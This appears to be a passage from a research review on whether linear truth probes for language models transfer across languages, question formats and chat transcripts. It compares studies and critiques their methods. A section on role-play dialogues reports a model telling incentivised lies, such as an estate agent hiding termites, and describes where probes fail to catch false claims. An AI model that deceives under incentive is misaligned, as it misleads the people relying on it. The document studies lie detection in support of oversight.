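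The choice of layer and token may exaggerate the problem. The final layer prepares the model's next token, and when the answer is a place name, that token is usually in the language's own script. On multiple-choice questions the answer starts with A, B, C or D in every language, and there the English-trained detectors lost much less. On science questions they scored 0.70 in German, 0.62 in Hindi and 0.62 in Bengali, compared with 0.73, 0.69 and 0.64 for detectors trained on the same language. Some of the loss on capitals may therefore come from the script of the answer rather than from how the model encodes correctness. The false-premise probes of Xiao and colleagues also transferred worse in the last layers than in the middle ones.

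Some of the labels are wrong. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact reference answer, ignoring capitalization. When they checked 50 answers about capital cities by hand in each language, the rule matched their judgment on 90% in English but only 80% to 82% in the other languages. Most of the errors outside English were right answers spelled differently from the reference, such as a variant of "Kingstown" in Bengali. The models therefore know somewhat more in these languages than the table suggests, and the labeling errors probably lower the AUROC of every detector tested in these languages.

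### English and Arabic

If weaker knowledge were the main cause, detectors should transfer worst in models whose error rates differ most between languages. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, provide data to check this. They had GPT-4o translate TruthfulQA into Arabic, corrected the translation by hand and kept 772 questions in both languages. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer. A bilingual annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of 180 sampled answers, some of which were to questions from a second Arabic dataset. The researchers then trained a small neural network on answers in one language and tested it on 193 answers in the same language or the other one. The table gives the average AUROC over six training runs.

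| Model | Arabic answers, trained on Arabic | Arabic answers, trained on English | English answers, trained on English | English answers, trained on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.573 |
| Silma-9B | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.700 | 0.439 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.715 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.698 | 0.597 |
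| Aya-23-8B | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.829 | 0.573 |

Alansari and colleagues write that transfer between languages "consistently degrades performance" in all models. Their result for Phi-4-mini contradicts this. Its English-trained detector did as well on Arabic answers as its Arabic-trained one, since the difference of 0.004 is smaller than the variation between training runs. Aya's English-trained detector lost only 0.03 on Arabic answers, but its Arabic-trained detector lost 0.26 on English ones. In Silma, an Arabic-optimised version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, both detectors ranked answers slightly worse than chance when tested on the other language.

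The paper's F1 scores make it possible to work out how often several of the models were wrong. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. A detector that flags every answer has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of answers that are wrong. Some detectors had exactly the same F1 in all six runs, which suggests that they were doing this. Solving for p gives these error rates:

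| Model | Wrong in English | Wrong in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 72% | 73% |
| Silma-9B | 63% | 65% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65% | 77% |
| Aya-23-8B | 66% | 77% |

A difference in error rates can't explain why Silma's detectors fail completely when transferred, because Silma is wrong almost equally often in both languages. Phi-4-mini makes clearly more mistakes in Arabic, yet its English-trained detector performs no worse there. Silma could still make different kinds of mistakes in the two languages.

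These gaps in knowledge are small compared with those on capitals, where average accuracy fell from 77% in English to 26% in Urdu. Calvo Figueras and colleagues, who used professional translations of TruthfulQA, also found smaller differences in truthfulness between languages than they had expected. The gaps are probably larger on capitals because those questions include many obscure counties, while many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA circulate in several languages. The size of the knowledge effect thus depends on the questions as well as the language, so a drop measured on one dataset is a poor guide to the drop on another.

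Another approach is to fix the mix of right and wrong answers in advance. Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) did this in *MULTIHALUDET* by translating existing answers into French, Bengali and Amharic and keeping the English labels. For Mistral-7B on one of their datasets, AUROC fell from 0.984 in English to 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bengali and 0.785 in Amharic, so detection can get harder even when the proportion of wrong answers stays the same. But Alvi and colleagues don't clearly say that they trained the detector only on English, so this is weak evidence about transfer. Most of the answers also didn't come from the model they probed, so most of the labels don't mark that model's own mistakes.

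### What the Arabic–English detector reads

Even the good results for Phi-4-mini are weak evidence on whether English and Arabic share a truth direction, because the detector receives a summary of how activations change from layer to layer rather than the activations themselves. For every second layer, Alansari and colleagues turn the activation into a list of positive numbers that add up to one. They then compare neighbouring lists using cosine similarity and Wasserstein distance, and average each measure over all the tokens of the answer. They do the same for the model's attention patterns, and add statistics on the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens.

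A summary like this discards most information about direction. Renumbering the activation's dimensions in the same way at two neighbouring layers would leave the cosine similarity between the layers unchanged. A model could therefore store correctness in entirely different dimensions in English and Arabic and still produce the same features. Successful transfer shows that wrong answers disturb the model's processing in a similar way in both languages, but not that a linear probe trained on English activations would work in Arabic.

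Besides the English training data, the test also uses the test answers, though not their labels. Arabic token probabilities are generally lower and more spread out, so Alansari and colleagues rescale each feature separately in each language until its values follow a standard normal distribution. For the test language, they calculate this rescaling from the test answers. It is a stronger correction than centring because it matches a feature's whole distribution, not only its average. It can also change the AUROC, because it stretches each feature differently before the network combines them. The detectors trained and tested on one language had only an ordinary rescaling based on their training data, so the columns of the first table differ in method as well as in language. The difference in method may be why Phi-4-mini shows no loss.

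In Silma, the English-trained detector fails on Arabic answers because of the features that measure layer-to-layer changes in activations. With only these features, it scored 0.324, well below chance. Detectors trained and tested in the same language with these features scored 0.679 in English and 0.758 in Arabic, so the features are informative in both languages, but their relation to correctness is reversed. The English-trained detector scored 0.707 on Arabic with only the attention features and 0.753 with attention and token probabilities together, close to the Arabic-trained detector's 0.789. Leaving out the layer-to-layer features would therefore have made the transfer work, but someone without labelled Arabic answers would not have known to do this.

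Translated questions may also make transfer look easier than it is, so Alansari and colleagues used a second dataset, HalluScore, whose creators wrote its questions in Arabic, independently of TruthfulQA. Aya's English-trained detector scored 0.756 on it, against 0.798 for a detector trained on HalluScore. The same F1 calculation implies that Aya answered only about 12 of the 206 test questions correctly, so both scores are very uncertain.

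### A linear probe trained on French

A better test of a shared direction comes from Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, who used a linear probe on the activations themselves and no data from the test language. Their probe takes a weighted average of a token's activations across all layers and applies one direction to the result:

h̄ = Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ, p(correct) = σ(v · h̄ + b).

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, and v is the direction. The probe learns v, the constant b and the layer weights α_ℓ, which are positive and add up to one. Kyriakou and colleagues trained it on French answers and tested it on five other languages, using up to 5,237 questions per language from MKQA, a set of translated search questions, and 4,215 exam questions from Global-MMLU. The models wrote their answers instead of choosing from a list, and GPT-4.1 models judged the answers. The table gives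 the AUROC of the French-trained probe at the last token of the answer, with the AUROC of a probe trained on the test language in brackets.

| Test language | Qwen3-8B, MKQA | Llama-3.1-8B, MKQA | Qwen3-8B, Global-MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B, Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 (0.83) | 0.77 (0.81) | 0.74 (0.77) | 0.78 (0.78) |
| English | 0.70 (0.78) | 0.76 (0.78) | 0.72 (0.76) | 0.75 (0.77) |
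| Polish | 0.73 (0.82) | 0.74 (0.79) | 0.75 (0.79) | 0.77 (0.76) |
| Russian | 0.80 (0.79) | 0.78 (0.83) | 0.72 (0.80) | 0.73 (0.79) |
| Japanese | 0.64 (0.87) | 0.77 (0.80) | 0.72 (0.79) | 0.72 (0.73) |

On average, training on French instead of the test language lowers performance by only about 0.05, much less than the 0.12 to 0.18 that Datta and colleagues' detectors lost on capitals. Part of the difference may come from the languages, since four of the five here are European. The probe also has access to the middle layers, and its performance fell when Kyriakou and colleagues removed them. Removing late layers sometimes improved transfer, perhaps because the probe had picked up features specific to French there.

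Japanese answers to MKQA are the exception for Qwen3-8B, with a loss of 0.23. Weaker knowledge probably doesn't explain this, because the model answers 12% of these questions correctly in Japanese and 13% in Russian, where the French-trained probe loses nothing. Different encoding doesn't fully explain it either, because a difference-of-means probe, which Kyriakou and colleagues also tested across languages, reached 0.83 on the same Japanese answers, though it did much worse on Japanese exam questions (0.52). Whether a direction appears to transfer can therefore depend on the method used to estimate it.

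Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that the two causes affect different measures. They find that ranking, measured by AUROC, broadly gets worse as the test language becomes less similar to the training language. Calibration, meaning how well the predicted probabilities match the actual share of correct answers, depends more on the difference in the model's accuracy between the two languages. This makes sense because a probe trained where 27% of answers are correct will tend to be overconfident where only 14% are.

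Some of the French results don't fit this pattern. On MKQA, Qwen3-8B's probe separates right from wrong answers better in Russian than in English, although English is closer to French. Llama-3.1-8B is about as accurate on MKQA in Spanish (24%) as in French (27%), yet the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy rises from 0.11 in French to 0.54 in Spanish. In Russian, where the model's accuracy is only 17%, the gap is 0.11. The Spanish AUROC is 0.77, so the probe still ranks the answers fairly well, but the overall level of its probabilities is wrong. A shift in the average activation between French and Spanish would have this effect even if the model answered the same questions correctly in both languages.

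The signal that transfers may also be the model's confidence in its answer rather than a separate representation of correctness. Kyriakou and colleagues compared their probe with a measure that requires no training, the probability the model assigned to its own answer, adjusted for length. On Qwen3-8B's Spanish, Russian and Japanese answers, this measure had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.81, while the probe's ranged from 0.64 to 0.82. The probe was much better calibrated, but little better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

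### Sentences that mix Hindi and English

The highest transfer scores come from *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026), a study of Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia use when typing. Singh assembled 2,242 questions in Hindi and 1,190 in English, each with a passage containing the answer. Singh then made a Hinglish version of each Hindi item by replacing up to about 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English words from a dictionary. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered every item, which gave 17,022 answers. An answer counted as correct if its words overlapped enough with those of the reference answer.

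Linear probes trained on English answers scored between 0.876 and 0.939 on Hinglish, and probes trained on Hindi scored between 0.939 and 0.991. Singh concludes that the signal persists when Hindi and English are mixed. However, Hinglish is not a strict test of the Hindi-trained probes, because each Hinglish item is an altered copy of a Hindi item in the probes' training data. The mixing is also artificial. Real Hinglish switches irregularly between the languages, and its spellings of Hindi words vary.

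A more serious doubt is whether the labels are accurate. Mistral-7B answered 60.9% of the English questions correctly by this measure, but only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi ones, even though each passage contained the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 81.5% to 3.3%. Weaker knowledge alone can't easily explain such large drops. The models' instructions were in English, so they may sometimes have given the right answer in English, which would be marked wrong because it shared no words with the Hindi reference. A probe could then do well by detecting the answer's language rather than whether it was correct.

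Two other results are consistent with this explanation. All six English-trained probes, covering three models and two token positions, scored higher on Hinglish than on English. For example, the Llama-3.1-8B probe at the last token of the answer scored 0.811 on English and 0.924 on Hinglish. A probe should ordinarily do best in the language it was trained on, so the Hinglish labels are probably easier to predict for reasons unrelated to truth. In Mistral-7B, a Hindi-trained probe reached 0.939 at layer 2, before the model had written any of its answer. A layer that early is more likely to reflect surface features of the text than a judgement about the answer. Judging the answers by meaning, whatever language they are in, would show how much of the transfer remains.

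## Does a probe trained on statements work on questions and answers?

A probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" has to read a different kind of token when it is applied to "Where is Paris? France", even though the fact and the language are the same. Marks and Tegmark's statements end in a full stop, so the probe reads an activation from just after the claim is complete. A question-and-answer pair usually ends on the answer itself, so the probe reads the activation for "France" or, in a multiple-choice test, for a bare letter such as "B", which means nothing until attention has brought in the text of option B. An activation also reflects which token it belongs to, so the activations for answer letters probably share a component that those for full stops lack. This component would shift the activations, which can ruin accuracy at a fixed threshold without affecting the AUROC.

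Question formats also change the text around the answer. A multiple-choice prompt lists several options, most of them false, without asserting any of them. The question "Where is Paris?" doesn't assert that Paris is in any particular country, so there is no claim to evaluate until the model combines the question with an answer. The label therefore changes from "this sentence is true" to "this answer is right". The new label is still close to statement truth if a researcher supplied the answer, but if the model wrote it, the label marks answer correctness, and a drop in the probe's performance could come from the change in what the label measures as well as from the new format.

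### An early comparison of formats

The 2024 LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise* is an early test of transfer between formats. It used eight methods to train about 1,500 linear probes on 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, then tested them on all the datasets. Thirteen of the datasets contain questions and answers, in two formats. Eight offer two choices and end with one of them, for example after the words "Between choice 1 and choice 2, the sentiment of this passage is". The other five give a question and an answer, then add "The probability of the answer being plausible is", so the probe reads a token several words after the answer.

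The author grouped the datasets by how well probes transferred between them, and the three groups matched the three formats, which were two-choice questions, another question format and plain statements. The two-choice questions were the best training data and also the easiest to transfer to. Statements were generally the worst training data, but pairs of city statements joined by "and" beat every other dataset, and nobody in the discussion could explain why. The author guesses that probes trained on statements or two-choice questions overfit to the token that settles whether the text is true. The phrase added in the other question format moves the probe away from that token. The grouping doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the content also differs. Half of the two-choice datasets ask for the sentiment or topic of a passage, while the other question format contains science, reading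 and common-sense questions.

The post measures transfer by "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 on, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best one, a difference-of-means probe trained on the topics of encyclopedia entries, recovered 92.8% on average. These figures include results on the statement datasets, and a weak probe can score well on this measure. If the best probe on a two-choice dataset is right 62.5% of the time, flipping a coin recovers 80%. When commenters raised this problem, the author replied that the best accuracies had seemed sensible, but the post gives only one of them. The author also used TruthfulQA to check whether the probes merely detect likely text, and concluded that 94.6% of the probes that recovered more than 80% detect more than that. Many of them still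 did worse than prompting the model for a calibrated judgement.

### Which models have a consistent direction?

A probe can carry a truth direction over to questions only if the model has a reasonably stable one. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* with eight Llama models, the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. The probes were logistic regression, difference of means, a small neural network and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between true and false statements.

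The results improved with the model's general ability:

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that only more capable models represent truth consistently. They also argue that when probes fail on negation, as Levinstein and Herrmann found, the cause is inconsistency in the model, not the probing method. Their evidence is that the four kinds of probe performed almost equally well from the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards.

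They count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. Their conclusion also depends on which layer they read. For each model, they used only the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P about equally strong in the chat version, before transfer to negated facts recovers in the middle layers. The failures on two topics may therefore be due more to the choice of layer 12 than to Llama-3.1-8B itself. Layer choice is less likely to explain the results for Llama-2-7B, because Spanish translations were the only topic for which any layer clearly separated true from false statements.

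Statements joined with "and" or "or" caused less trouble. After training on both affirmative and negated statements, all four probes in Llama-3.1-8B scored above 0.5 on these joined statements, and on three topics they scored higher with "and" than with "or".

### From simple facts to exam questions and trivia

For the main test, Bao and colleagues used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and trained the probes on all the simple statements, including the negated ones needed to find t_G. They then applied the probes to two sets of questions without retraining.

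One test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It took 50 questions per subject and paired each with its correct answer and one incorrect answer, so the text ended in a line like "Answer: B". The other test used TriviaQA, where the answers are short phrases. For each question, the model generated 20 answers, sampled from its own probabilities. The MMLU test is thus close to a test of statement truth, while the TriviaQA test measures whether the model's own answers are correct.

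The probes ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance on both sets. Poulis and colleagues describe this transfer as weaker than the transfer to logical variations of the training statements. Yet probes trained on MMLU generally had an even lower AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on statements. This is surprising, because training a probe in the test setting normally gives the best result. One possible reason is that the model doesn't know the answers to many expert questions, whereas it knows most of the simple facts in the statements. The labels for questions it can't answer are unrelated to its activations and add noise to training. If so, much of the shortfall on MMLU comes from gaps in the model's knowledge and little of it from the change of format.

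Bao and colleagues also tested the probes on MMLU questions preceded by no examples, by five correctly answered examples, or by two correct examples followed by three wrong ones. The probes generally classified answers better with examples, and whether the last three were wrong made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues infer that the probes respond to the final question and answer and treat the rest as context. The examples may therefore help by showing the format. A base model continues text of any kind, and five question-and-answer pairs make it clearer that the letter after "Answer:" is meant to answer the question.

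The result with wrong examples might not hold at every layer. Bao and colleagues' probes read layer 12 of 32, and they note that the result agrees with an earlier finding that a model's early layers are insensitive to false examples. A probe on a later layer, closer to the model's output, could be more sensitive to a run of wrong answers.

The probes also transferred to science questions, yes-no questions and one-sentence summaries of news articles, where the right answer depends on a passage in the prompt. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the science passages state real facts. An answer that agrees with the passage is usually also true, so the test doesn't show which of these properties the probes detect. The true and false summaries came from different collections, so a probe could have separated them by style.

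### Filtering the model's answers

Bao and colleagues then used a statement-trained probe to filter answers to TriviaQA. They chose the support vector machine, which gave the most reliable probabilities, and kept only the answers it rated more likely true than false. They kept 80.26% of the sampled answers, and 64.06% of those were correct, compared with 55.29% of all sampled answers.

These three percentages determine the rest of the results, shown here as shares of all answers:

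| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accepts | 51.4% | 28.8% |
| Probe rejects | 3.9% | 15.9% |

The filter keeps 93% of the correct answers but also lets through 65% of the wrong ones. Its rejections are more reliable than its acceptances, since four out of five rejected answers are wrong, while more than a third of the accepted answers are also wrong.

Part of the problem may be the threshold. The probe classified 80% of the model's answers as true, though only a little over half were correct, which is what a shift in scores between statements and answers would produce. A stricter threshold would reject more wrong answers but also more correct ones. The probe also seems only modestly able to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.64 when computed from its true/false classifications alone, although its full range of scores may rank the answers somewhat better. The probe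 wasn't compared with the probability the model assigned to each answer, so it isn't clear that this improvement required a probe.

### Facts, counting and arithmetic

Exam questions differ from simple statements in difficulty as well as format. To study difficulty separately, Poulis and colleagues used only statements and varied how many steps it takes to check them. Their factual statements are all about the locations of cities, so the knowledge required stays the same. The simplest name the country one city is in, and others negate such a statement or join two with "and". Harder ones require counting, for example whether exactly two cities on a list are in Germany. A separate set contains arithmetic statements with one, two or three operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52".

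In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on single facts at layer 25 transferred well to negated and joined facts but poorly to counting over longer lists. A probe trained on lists of two cities also transferred poorly to longer lists. Its AUROC fell from about 1.0 on lists of two to 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82 on them. The drop of 0.43, split the same way as for English and Urdu answers, consists of 0.18 from the harder task and 0.25 from training on a different task.

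The difficulty starts at three cities and changes little from three to five. With two cities, a model can check the statement "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France" without counting, because it is equivalent to two claims joined by "and". Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model uses this shortcut. The statements also get longer as they get harder, so length could contribute to the drop.

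Arithmetic shows a similar decline. Probes trained on one operation do much worse on two and worse still on three, and even a probe trained on two operations scores below 0.65 on three. The truth of a sum also becomes readable at a later layer than the truth of a simple fact. At layer 12, a probe trained and tested on single operations has an AUROC of only about 0.65, compared with nearly 1 for simple facts. Bao and colleagues read layer 12 of the base version for every MMLU subject, including mathematics, so they may have used too early a layer for some questions.

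Poulis and colleagues propose that difficulty explains why Bao and colleagues' probes transferred less well to MMLU and TriviaQA. This is plausible for MMLU, where many questions need several steps. It is less plausible for TriviaQA, where questions such as "Where in England was Judi Dench born?" mostly take a single fact to answer. Trivia is hard because the facts are obscure, and the city statements don't test obscure facts.

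### Asking the model to judge

Poulis and colleagues tested the statements alone and also in a question-and-answer format, with "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. The facts stay the same, but the probe now reads the colon after "Answer", where the model is about to answer, instead of the full stop at the end of the statement.

Adding the question had opposite effects on two kinds of transfer. Transfer between formats got worse. For single, negated and joined facts, the truth directions with and without the question were almost at right angles in many layers. Probes trained on bare statements lost much of their AUROC when tested on the same kinds of statement with the question added. The drop was sharp at some layers for single and negated facts, and consistent for counting. Arithmetic probes lost less.

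Probes transferred better between tasks when the question was included in both training and testing. At layer 25, a probe trained on single arithmetic operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple, negated and joined facts without the question and 1.0 with it. A probe trained on two operations transferred weakly to these facts without the question but reached 0.96 with it. Counting remained hard in every format. In the two Gemma models that Poulis and colleagues tested, transfer improved mainly from counting to simple facts, so which transfers improve depends on the model family.

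The question probably helps because it makes different tasks end in the same way. After a bare statement about a city or a sum, the model only has to predict the text that comes next, which doesn't require working out whether the statement is true. When the question is added, the model has to answer yes or no at the same token in both tasks. A probe trained on one task can then pick up a signal that the others share.

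The control experiments mostly support this. Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with "Read the following sentence." or with the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright.", keeping "Answer:" at the end. Both changes moved the truth direction less than the real question did, and neither improved transfer between tasks, so extra words alone are not enough. Removing "Answer:" but keeping the question gave directions close to those for bare statements, which suggests that the effect appears only once the model is about to respond. Changing the colon after "Answer" to a full stop made little difference.

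The improved signal could reflect the model's judgement of the statement or its preparation to write "Yes". Directions from prompts asking for "TRUE or FALSE" closely matched those from prompts asking for yes or no, which is some evidence that the signal isn't tied to one particular word. But "TRUE" and "Yes" both express agreement, so a signal for agreeing would give the same result.

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models answer exam, trivia and maths questions, then asked each model whether its answer was correct. They separated judgement from agreement by reversing what the model's response means. They trained a difference-of-means probe on the final layer, using whether the answers were actually correct as labels. Its AUROC was 0.741 at the last token of the answer, 0.812 after the model had read the question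 about correctness, and 0.818 just before the verdict. Asking for a judgement thus made correctness easier to read, in line with the explanation above.

They trained a probe on the ordinary yes-no question and applied it to other instructions. Asking for "A" or "B" instead of "Yes" or "No" cost less than 0.01 on average compared with a probe trained on those instructions. Reversing the meaning of the response usually cost much more:

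| Instruction | Probe trained on the yes-no question | Same probe with expression removed | Probe trained on this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| "False" means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| "0" means correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |

If the model followed the reversed instruction, the AUROC would fall well below 0.5 for a probe that detected only the coming "Yes", but would hardly change for one that detected only the judgement. The actual values suggest that the probe detects a mixture of the two, much as a probe trained on affirmative statements mixes t_G and t_P. The balance varies, and in Qwen2.5-32B the AUROC for the negated question fell to 0.42.

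The third column shows that the two parts can be separated. Jang and colleagues took the activations for the same question and answer under two instructions and subtracted one from the other. Since the answer under judgement is the same, the difference reflects how the model has to respond. They collected the main directions of these differences, typically about eight, as the columns of a matrix E and removed them from the probe's direction w:

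w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w.

This step uses examples of negation from two other tasks, in which the model judged whether one sentence follows from another and whether a response is safe. It uses no labels for whether answers are correct. The corrected probe did almost as well on the negated question as a probe trained for that question.

Jang and colleagues trained their probes on answers to questions, so it remains untested whether the same correction would help a probe trained on bare statements. They also found that correctness can be read from the middle layers, before the form of the response begins to interfere. Poulis and colleagues measured transfer from arithmetic to facts at layer 25 of 32, which may be late enough that some of the improvement comes from the model preparing to agree or disagree.

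## Does a probe trained on statements work on chat transcripts?

Exam and trivia questions end with the answer being tested, so a probe at the last token reads the claim just as it ends. In a chat transcript, a false claim can come several messages before the end. Whether a probe trained on statements detects the claim depends heavily on where it appears and which token the probe reads.

### Lies told in role-play

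An early test on dialogues went well. Bürger and colleagues took their two-direction classifier, trained only on affirmative and negated statements, and applied it to lies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct told in role-play. The 26 scenarios come from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Each has one version that gives the model a reason to lie and one that doesn't, and neither instructs it to lie. In one scenario, a buyer asks an estate agent whether a house has any bugs. The house has hidden termites and the agent badly needs to sell it in one version, while in the other there is no infestation.

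The model wrote four replies to each of the 52 prompts, and the researchers stopped each one at the first full stop or exclamation mark. The first author then sorted the 208 replies by hand.

| Type of reply | Number | Two-direction classifier | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly truthful | 55 | 99% | 91% |
| Clear lie | 49 | 90% | 57% |
| Truthful but ambiguous | 23 | 85% | 73% |
| Ambiguous lie | 18 | 68% | 68% |
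| Other | 63 | not scored | not scored |

On the clear replies, the two-direction classifier averaged 95%, logistic regression 79% and contrast-consistent search 73%. Those replies are only half of the 208, and the table implies about 90% for the two-direction classifier once the ambiguous replies count too. (A figure of 82% also circulates, from an abstract by Bürger and colleagues on the conference website. It probably belongs to an earlier draft, since their conference slides give 93.8%.)

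Logistic regression had matched the two-direction classifier on new topics, but on the dialogues it missed 43% of the clear lies. Its accuracy on those lies had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across samples of training statements. Both results could come from a threshold that doesn't carry over from statements to dialogues, even if the direction still ranked the replies well.

The model mostly lied when it had an incentive to and told the truth when it didn't, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting the incentive instead of the lie. Bürger and colleagues checked this on honest replies that the model gave despite an incentive to lie. The two-direction classifier got 90% of these right, but there were only six.

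In all of these dialogues, the text stopped at the end of the sentence that contained the truth or the lie.

### Small talk after the falsehood

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested how well probes work when a conversation continues after a true or false claim. They put each of 5,202 true and false statements on Bürger and colleagues' six topics into three formats of short conversation that end with the assistant's claim. They then made three more versions of each format by adding further conversation after the claim, a fixed closing phrase, or both, for a total of twelve datasets.

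A probe that reads only the last token of a transcript may miss a false claim made earlier. Suppose a user asks where Paris is, and the assistant replies, "Paris is in Italy." If the transcript ends there, the last token completes the false claim. But suppose the user then says thanks and the assistant replies, "You're welcome, have a nice day!" The probe now reads the end of a goodbye. It can detect the falsehood only if attention has carried that information forward, and the location of Paris does little to help the model predict what follows a goodbye.

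The researchers ran all the conversations through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct and saved the last token's activation at several layers from 12 to 20. Bürger and colleagues had used layer 12, and the researchers added later layers because their own texts were longer. They then centred the activations separately for each topic within each format and trained linear probes on them.

All the formats contain the same statements, so a careless test would include the same facts in training and testing. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens avoided this by holding out one topic at a time. For example, to measure transfer from one format to another, they would train a probe on every topic except cities in the first format, then test it only on cities in the second. They repeated this for each topic, averaged the accuracies and ran the procedure ten times with different balanced samples. A probe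 therefore couldn't score well by using a feature that tracks truth only in statements about one topic, such as cities.

The paper presents the accuracies as graphs. Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to all the short conversations but very poorly to the longer ones, where the two-direction classifier also did poorly. Ministral did better than Llama on conversations. The paper attributes this to Ministral's instruction tuning, but the Llama model tested is also instruction-tuned.

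The change from statements to conversations does not fully explain the poor results, because a probe trained on one of the short conversation formats also failed on longer conversations, including those that differed from its training data only in the added talk. Overfitting was another concern, because each training set had fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. Reducing the activations to their 100 main components before training improved transfer slightly but left the pattern unchanged.

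A simple shift can't explain the poor transfer from short to long conversations, because centring had already removed it. A weaker signal might contribute. Bürger and colleagues had found that the squared projection onto t_G is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tokens in a statement, so a text four times as long would have about half the projection. They tentatively suggest that a longer text activates more concepts while the total size of the activation stays about the same, which leaves less for each concept. In Ichmoukhamedov and Martens's plots, the longer conversations occupied a much smaller region than the short ones. But if everything shrank equally, true and false conversations would stay on their own sides of a centred threshold. The poor transfer is compatible with two explanations: either the truth direction has rotated at the last token, or the signal there has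 become too weak compared with everything else the activation represents.

### Choosing which token to read

The activations at "Paris is in Italy." are the same whether or not a goodbye follows, because activations at each token don't depend on later text. The failure therefore doesn't mean that the model stops representing the false claim as false. A probe that reads the end of every assistant message would give this claim the same score in the short and the long conversation, though text before the claim can still affect the score.

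Reading more tokens raises the chance of a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of honest messages and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 40% of honest conversations with 50 assistant messages. Another option is to let the training procedure find the informative tokens. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe based on multiple-instance learning, which gives one label to a group of examples, here the tokens of a text, without specifying which of them carry the signal.

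Moving the point where a probe reads by just one or two tokens can change how well it works. von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on bare statements about cities and Spanish words, then applied it to one-sentence chat answers, some truthful and some in the voice of a persona such as a flat-earther. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.628 when it read the last token of the text and 0.900 when it read the end-of-turn token, which closes the assistant's message. The AUROC also rose, from 0.607 to 0.898, when the true and false answers both followed the same persona prompt, so the system prompt can't explain the gain.

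They suggest that the marker is a good place to read because it means little by itself and is the same in every conversation. Presenting the training statements as chat messages, in addition to reading at the marker, made no further difference to these answers (0.899). The benefit may be specific to the model, however:

| Training text and token read | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
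| Bare statements, last token of text | 0.628 | 0.840 | 0.625 |
| Statements in chat format, end-of-turn token | 0.899 | 0.735 | 0.672 |

In Gemma 3, the probe that seemed better suited to chat did worse. The Gemma comparisons change both the training format and the token, so they don't show which caused the difference.

### A fixed closing phrase

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tried to solve the problem with probes that still read the last token. They suspected that small talk weakens the last token's attention to the false claim, so they ended every conversation with the same phrase, a request for the model to judge whether the conversation contains truth or lies. They trained the probes on short conversations and tested them on longer ones.

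Transfer to the longer conversations improved greatly, both within each of the three formats and between formats. Transfer between different short formats sometimes got slightly worse, which is unsurprising because those conversations already ended with the claim and the phrase moves the probe away from it. In plots of the activations along the short conversations' two main directions of variation, the longer and short conversations looked drastically different without the phrase but had a similar shape and size with it.

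Adding the phrase introduces a question about truth and also makes all the conversations end in the same words. To separate these effects, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens replaced the phrase with a request to count the letters in the conversation. Transfer was better with this request than with no phrase, and consistently better with the phrase about truth than with the request. The shared ending therefore seems to account for part of the improvement, and the question about truth for the rest.

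This differs from what Poulis and colleagues found with single statements, where adding irrelevant sentences did not improve transfer between tasks. Their statements already all ended in a full stop, so there was little left to standardise. Standardising the ending can help much more when some conversations end in a factual claim and others in small talk.

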